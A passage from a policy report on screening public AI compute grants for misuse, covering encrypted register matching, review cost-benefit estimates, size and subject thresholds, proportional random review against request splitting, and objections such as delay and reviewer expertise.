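Programmes that don't want to pool their records could compare encrypted ones. The simplest method replaces each ORCID number with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given number. This gives little protection, because ORCID numbers are public. Anyone who obtained the codes could scramble every known number in the same way and see which matched.

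Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggest for cloud companies, is much stronger. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

1. Programme A turns each person's number into a hash, h, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result, hᵃ, to programme B.
2. B raises each result to its own secret power b and sends it back. B also sends A its own list, with each hash raised to the power b.
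3. A raises the entries on B's list to the power a, and looks for values that appear on both lists.

The lists match wherever the same person appears on both, because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The programmes do this in a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backwards to the secret powers. A learns which of its own users B also supports, and only the number of B's other users.

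This would answer much of the objection about commercial secrecy, since a cloud company could take part without revealing its customer list. It would also make it easier to share a register across borders. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report to the government of the customer's own country instead. Europe and the United States could keep separate registers and compare only encrypted numbers, although lawyers would still have to decide whether these numbers count as personal data.

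Encryption doesn't make ORCID numbers more reliable. Someone with two accounts would still look like two people, and many company employees have no account. The method also needs exact matches, so it can't easily handle a misspelt name or a similar abstract. A participant could add people to its list to find out whether the other side supports them, so the parties would need to limit searches and have someone audit them. After a match, the parties would still have to exchange the allocated hours and ask about the work.

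Encryption would add little for ACCESS and NAIRR because one team already runs the database that holds both sets of requests. It makes more sense between companies or countries.

### Computers outside the register

No register will cover every computer. University departments own clusters, companies own data centres, and foreign cloud providers have no reason to join an American scheme. Large developers often supply their own computing, so they would have to report themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator in such cases. Either measure would be out of proportion for a university with a few dozen GPUs.

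Privacy law is also a bigger obstacle for public programmes than for cloud providers. Heim and colleagues point out that rules such as the EU's data protection law mainly protect individuals, while their scheme would mostly record companies. A register of public grants would mostly name individual researchers and students. Programmes would need a clear legal basis for using those records in a misuse review, and would have to tell applicants about this use before they apply.

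For computing outside the register, programmes would have to rely on what applicants tell them. An application form could ask which other computers the project will use and for roughly how many hours, and staff could add those hours to the total. Applicants might understate them, but if the finished model needed far more training than the declared hours could provide, staff would have a reason to ask where the rest came from.

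## Where could thresholds be set, and what else should trigger review?

A complete register would show staff only each project's total allocation, and they would still have to decide which projects to review for misuse. Allocation size can help, but the subject of the work usually matters more. A few questions on the application form take so little effort that every applicant can answer them. If a programme uses size, it can raise the chance of review gradually as allocations grow, so applicants gain much less from splitting their requests.

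### When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, is worth more than the review costs:

p × H × s > C

Here p is the chance that the project is harmful, H is the harm measured in money, s is the chance that a review stops it, and C is the cost of the review and the delay.

The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that a full review costs $1,500 and that reviewers spot half of all harmful projects, as in the earlier example with 1,000 requests. Reviewers can stop 80% of the large projects they spot but only 40% of the small ones, because a refused applicant can rent 10,000 GPU-hours for about $18,000. Delay costs the small project $2,000 but adds no cost for the large one, because a panel is already judging its merit.

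| | Small grant, 10,000 GPU-hours | Large grant, 1 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project is harmful (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm (H) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Chance that review stops it (s) | 20% | 40% |
| Harm prevented on average (p × H × s) | $200 | $40,000 |
| Cost of review and delay (C) | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Worth a full review? | No | Yes |

A half-hour check of the small grant would be only just worthwhile. It costs $50 and detects a fifth of harmful projects, so it would prevent about $80 of harm.

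The chance and scale of harm affect the result most. If the small grant had the large one's values for s and C, a review would still not be worthwhile, because it would prevent $400 of harm at a cost of $1,500. If it had the large one's values for p and H instead, a review would prevent $20,000 of harm at a cost of $3,500. A small project on a dangerous subject could easily have similar values for p and H.

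These are also the inputs that people know least about. A programme can estimate the cost of a review to within a factor of two or three, but two experts might disagree a hundredfold about p. A large enough H will justify reviewing anything, so the programme should write down its assumptions before it sees the applications.

The cost of review should also include harmless projects that reviewers refuse by mistake. If they wrongly refused 2% of large grants, each worth $1.8 million in computing time, the loss would average $36,000 per review. Most of that value wouldn't be lost, since another team would get the hours, but mistaken refusals are still a good reason to prefer approving projects with conditions over refusing them.

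### Does review change what researchers do?

There is some evidence on s from research ethics, and it is mixed. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns, and found 446 that were resubmitted or published elsewhere after a rejection or withdrawal. In 217 of these, researchers had done nothing visible about the concern, in 153 they had mainly changed the wording, and in only 76 (17%) had they changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

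Stanford University had more encouraging results from reviewing projects before the research starts. Applicants for certain AI grants must complete its Ethics and Society Review before they get any money (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project.

Neither figure measures prevented harm. The Stanford figure is self-reported by researchers in the first year of one university's scheme. The ICLR figure leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also describes reviewers who saw nearly finished work and had no influence after rejecting it. Nishi and colleagues noticed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions. A compute programme is closer to the Stanford case, because it reviews projects early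 and can hold back hours until a team has done what it promised. Even if s were only 10% for the large grant, a review would prevent $10,000 of harm for $1,500.

The conference study also suggests using more than one reviewer. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. The single staff member who assesses a British Gateway application could easily miss such a concern.

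### Four designs and five requests

Suppose a programme sets its threshold at 50,000 GPU-hours, the limit of EuroHPC's Fast Lane, and receives five requests. One is for a large weather-forecasting model. Two come from colleagues building the same tool for finding flaws in software. A biologist wants to predict which mutations help a virus infect human cells, and a safety researcher wants to test how easily further training removes a model's safeguards.

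The table compares four ways of choosing what to review, using the same costs and detection rates as before. "Full" means a full review, and "short" means a half-hour check of the applicant's answers.

| Request | GPU-hours | Size alone | Size with aggregation | Size plus subject triggers | Same questions for everyone, deeper review by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 300,000 | Full | Full | Full | Short and full |
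| Software-flaw tool, first request | 30,000 | None | Full, with the second | None | Short |
| Software-flaw tool, second request | 30,000 | None | Full, with the first | None | Short |
| Virus mutations | 2,000 | None | None | Full | Short |
| Removing safeguards | 3,000 | None | None | Full | Short |
| Cost of reviews | | $1,500 | $3,000 | $4,500 | $1,750 |
| Sensitive projects whose risks reviewers spot, on average, out of three | | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

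These requests are deliberately awkward, but they show what each design tends to miss. A programme mainly concerned with large new general-purpose models would get better results from reviewing by allocation size. A programme could also combine all the methods, which would put every sensitive project through full review for $6,250.

**Size alone.** Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed something close to this for NAIRR. Small users would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. Large projects would go through an extended review and follow rules on publication, and might need outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Their best argument for using size is that people struggle to predict how others will use a model. For example,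 someone could turn a tool for discovering medicines into one for designing poisons, so a project's stated purpose may be a poor guide to its danger.

Britain has come closest to this in practice. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours for AI in science. Two independent experts assessed each application against four criteria, including one on ethical or responsible research that Gateway lacks.

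**Size with aggregation.** Adding related requests together catches the software tool, whose two halves total 60,000 hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for cloud companies, which would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. Like Egan and Heim, it concludes that the companies would probably need to share information. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls splitting one training run among providers "compute structuring" and warns that new training methods make it easier because they need less communication between sites. It says it is unclear how often anyone will try this.

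Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) prefers a group to submit one proposal for cloud credits rather than several small ones, but it may break requests above $100,000 into phases that the team submits quarterly. Phases are a sensible way to share a limited budget, but staff reviewing for misuse would need to count all the phases as one request.

**Size plus subject triggers.** A subject trigger sends a project to review because of its data or purpose, whatever its size. One is needed for the virus and safeguards projects, whose requests total only 5,000 hours. The revoked US executive order set a partial precedent with its lower threshold for biological models, but that threshold still depended on size, and the virus project would have been far below it.

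A trigger should be narrower than "biology", which would bring in every team designing a better enzyme. It could name certain kinds of data, such as measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on data. Programmes already collect some of the information they would need. The NAIRR Pilot, for example, asks applicants which public datasets and software their project will use, and how.

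A trigger for work on safeguards would mostly flag people who are trying to make AI safer, so reviewers should ask questions rather than assume guilt. They might ask whether the team plans to publish the weakened model or only its findings. A sensitive subject shouldn't count against an applicant, because it may be one that the government wants to support. *Strategic Assets*, from Britain's Sovereign AI programme, lists dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, among the areas the programme wants to support, and says that companies using the AI Research Resource undergo due diligence.

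Any list of subjects will have gaps. The software tool isn't on this one, and applicants can describe their work without using the listed words.

**Every applicant could answer the same questions, with deeper review for larger projects.** Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is the best working example. Every applicant submits a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how the research design reduces them. The funder judges merit first, so the ethics panel reads only the proposals that are likely to win money. Bernstein and colleagues report that in the first year, the panel asked for further discussion with all the large projects and 29% of the small ones. Misuse was among the issues it raised most often.

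The process is still in use at Stanford HAI, whose *2026 Seed Grants* requires a one-page statement for grants of up to $75,000. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running the review to recommend that NSF promote similar reflection in its own grants. The European Parliament wanted an ethics condition for EuroHPC that would have relied on the appraisal that the EU's main research programme already uses.

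But Stanford's panel handled only 41 proposals that year. A programme that sent 29% of 1,000 small requests to full review would pay about $435,000. A form limited to questions about misuse should flag far fewer requests, since Stanford's panel also considers fairness, missing viewpoints and unrepresentative data.

Three questions would probably be enough for a short form. What could someone do with the finished model that they can't do now? Who will receive it? Does the project use sensitive data or weaken an existing model's safeguards? Most applicants could answer in a few sentences.

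### Replacing the sharp threshold

If staff review every request of size T or more and nothing smaller, a request just below T gets no review. Work of size T can therefore escape review if a team splits it into two requests. Adding related requests together helps only when staff can tell that they are related.

A programme could instead set the chance of review at the request's size divided by T, so every request for T or more would be reviewed. With T at 50,000 GPU-hours, a request for 500 GPU-hours would have a 1% chance of review, and a request for 10,000 would have a 20% chance.

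If a team divides work of size T into n equal parts, each part has a 1/n chance of review, and the chance that staff review at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

| Number of equal parts | Chance of at least one review, sharp threshold | Chance of at least one review, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 67% |
| 10 | 0% | 65% |
| Very many | 0% | About 63% |

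The proportional rule gives work of size T one review on average, however the team divides it. Splitting only makes the actual number uncertain, because staff may select two of the parts for review or none. Larger projects are less likely to avoid review by splitting. Work of size 2T in four equal parts would face at least one review about 94% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that reviewing one part exposes the whole. The second assumption is optimistic, because a reviewer might see nothing odd about half of a project. If a reviewed part revealed the rest only half the time, the chance of discovery would fall to 44% for two parts and about 39% for very many. Asking applicants about related requests would also help here. The programme should keep the result of each draw, so that nobody can withdraw a request and resubmit it for another chance to avoid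 review.

Random review adds cost. If 100 applicants each requested 10,000 hours, staff would do about 20 full reviews at a total of $30,000, whereas a sharp threshold at 50,000 hours would require none. A higher T would save money but make review less likely for medium-sized requests. To avoid delaying small projects, the programme could randomly select projects after making awards and review those selected before releasing their remaining hours.

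In return, the programme would learn what small grants contain. If staff found a problem in a request that had a 10% chance of review, they could count it as about ten similar requests. After a few years, these counts would give a rough estimate of how risk varies with grant size.

Researchers have proposed spot checks without tying them to allocation size. Heim and colleagues criticised the US executive order and the draft EU AI Act for having no practical system of random inspections. Heim and Anderljung wanted spot checks to verify that NAIRR users were doing what they had described.

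### How high should a threshold be?

Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. By that reasoning, a few questions on a form need no threshold, while a two-month panel review needs a high one. The NAIRR Task Force, however, suggested a much lower threshold for merit review, capping start-up requests at about $1,000 of computing (about 560 H100-hours at $1.80 each) and sending anything larger to peer reviewers. At that level, even a Gateway-sized request would have waited for a quarterly panel.

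Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the threshold as a fraction of the computation behind the most advanced models. For general-purpose models, this is no longer much use to public programmes, because the largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and even 1% of that would take about 700,000 H100-class hours. They also wanted different thresholds for different fields, which works better. A tenth of the computation behind xTrimoPGLM, the large biological model discussed earlier, is about 42,000 hours, well within the range of public grants.

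A field needs its own compute threshold only if more computation makes its models more dangerous. Where that is doubtful, as in biology, it may be better to trigger review by subject, whatever the size of the allocation.

### FLOP or GPU-hours?

The threshold is best set in FLOP and published in GPU-hours. A threshold in FLOP still applies when a centre buys new machines, and it can be compared with legal thresholds. But applicants request GPU-hours, and accounting systems record them. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100-hours provide as much training compute as about 160,000 hours on an A100 or 20,000 on a GB200. A programme could publish the GPU-hour threshold for each machine on its website and update the list whenever it adds a new type of chip.

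Staff have to assume a utilisation rate before an award, but they can measure it afterwards. The export proposal would have cloud companies report FLOP totals calculated from measured rates.

### How often should the rules change?

Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a legal threshold needs updating. A grant programme could manage with checking twice a year, perhaps when its review panel meets, and again when it installs new hardware. The programme should judge each application by the rules in force on the day it arrived, because a team may have spent weeks preparing it.

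The list of subjects that trigger review probably needs revisiting more often than the allocation threshold. A new open-weight model can suddenly make some kinds of small project more worrying, and specialists could add a question about it without changing anything else.

A programme should raise the threshold if its own reviews show that projects just above it are nearly always harmless. Cheaper computing is a weaker reason to raise it, because it doesn't make a model of a given size any safer.

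### Should programmes publish their thresholds?

Applicants would find it harder to deliberately stay below a secret threshold, but the threshold would probably leak, because applicants talk to each other and would soon notice which requests took longer. Secrecy would also make decisions look arbitrary and let staff treat similar applicants differently. ACCESS publishes its size limits and applies them strictly for fairness. The Task Force wanted NAIRR to publish the criteria it would use to judge proposals on privacy and civil rights.

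The proportional rule makes this choice easier because there is no cutoff for applicants to stay below. A programme could publish the formula, the questions and the broad subjects that trigger review. It could reasonably keep a few details private, such as the exact signs that specialists look for in a biological dataset.

### Objections to heavier review

Delay is a particular problem for start-ups. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, draws on ten interviews about Poland's two new AI computing centres. Half of those interviewed named bureaucracy as a possible barrier, and one start-up wanted a decision within four weeks at most. Neither centre had opened yet, so the interviewees were describing expectations, not experiences. A misuse panel that takes two months would exceed the start-up's four-week limit, but a half-hour check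 could fit even within the four working days that EuroHPC JU allows for Fast Lane.

Six of the ten people in the same interviews worried about protecting intellectual property, and one start-up said that data accounted for up to 95% of its value. Companies may therefore resist detailed questions about their training data. Reviewers can often work from a description of the data rather than a copy, but the programme would have to promise confidentiality and limit who reads the answers.

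Heavier review could also widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. Unlike a small college, a wealthy university has staff who help with applications and its own cluster, which may let its researchers avoid the review altogether. This is a good argument against long forms. Stanford's researchers wanted more guidance on what to write, so programmes could offer sample answers and a person to call. American programmes could also train the "Campus Champions", who already help colleagues at their institutions use ACCESS machines.

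Exempting projects from review because they have passed a university's ethics board would be a mistake. Bernstein and colleagues explain that American boards protect the people who take part in research and, under federal rules, should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. Most AI projects never go before a board. An exemption would therefore favour institutions with more committees, even though no one may have considered misuse.

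The most serious objection is that today's reviewers lack the right training. A specialist in computational science may not recognise a dangerous virus model. Untrained reviewers might approve hazardous work because the code is efficient, or refuse useful safety research because its title sounds alarming. Nishi and colleagues also found that authors dismissed criticism from reviewers who seemed to misunderstand their work, and recommended matching reviewers more closely to the field.

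The programmes could share a small panel of specialists in biology, cybersecurity and AI safety, who would see only the requests that staff had flagged. Stanford drew its panel from nine fields, including medicine and philosophy. Applicants should also be able to appeal. ACCESS already gives them four weeks to do so and expects its reviewers to respond within two, but sends the appeal back to the original reviewers if possible. A different specialist should decide appeals against refusals on grounds of misuse.
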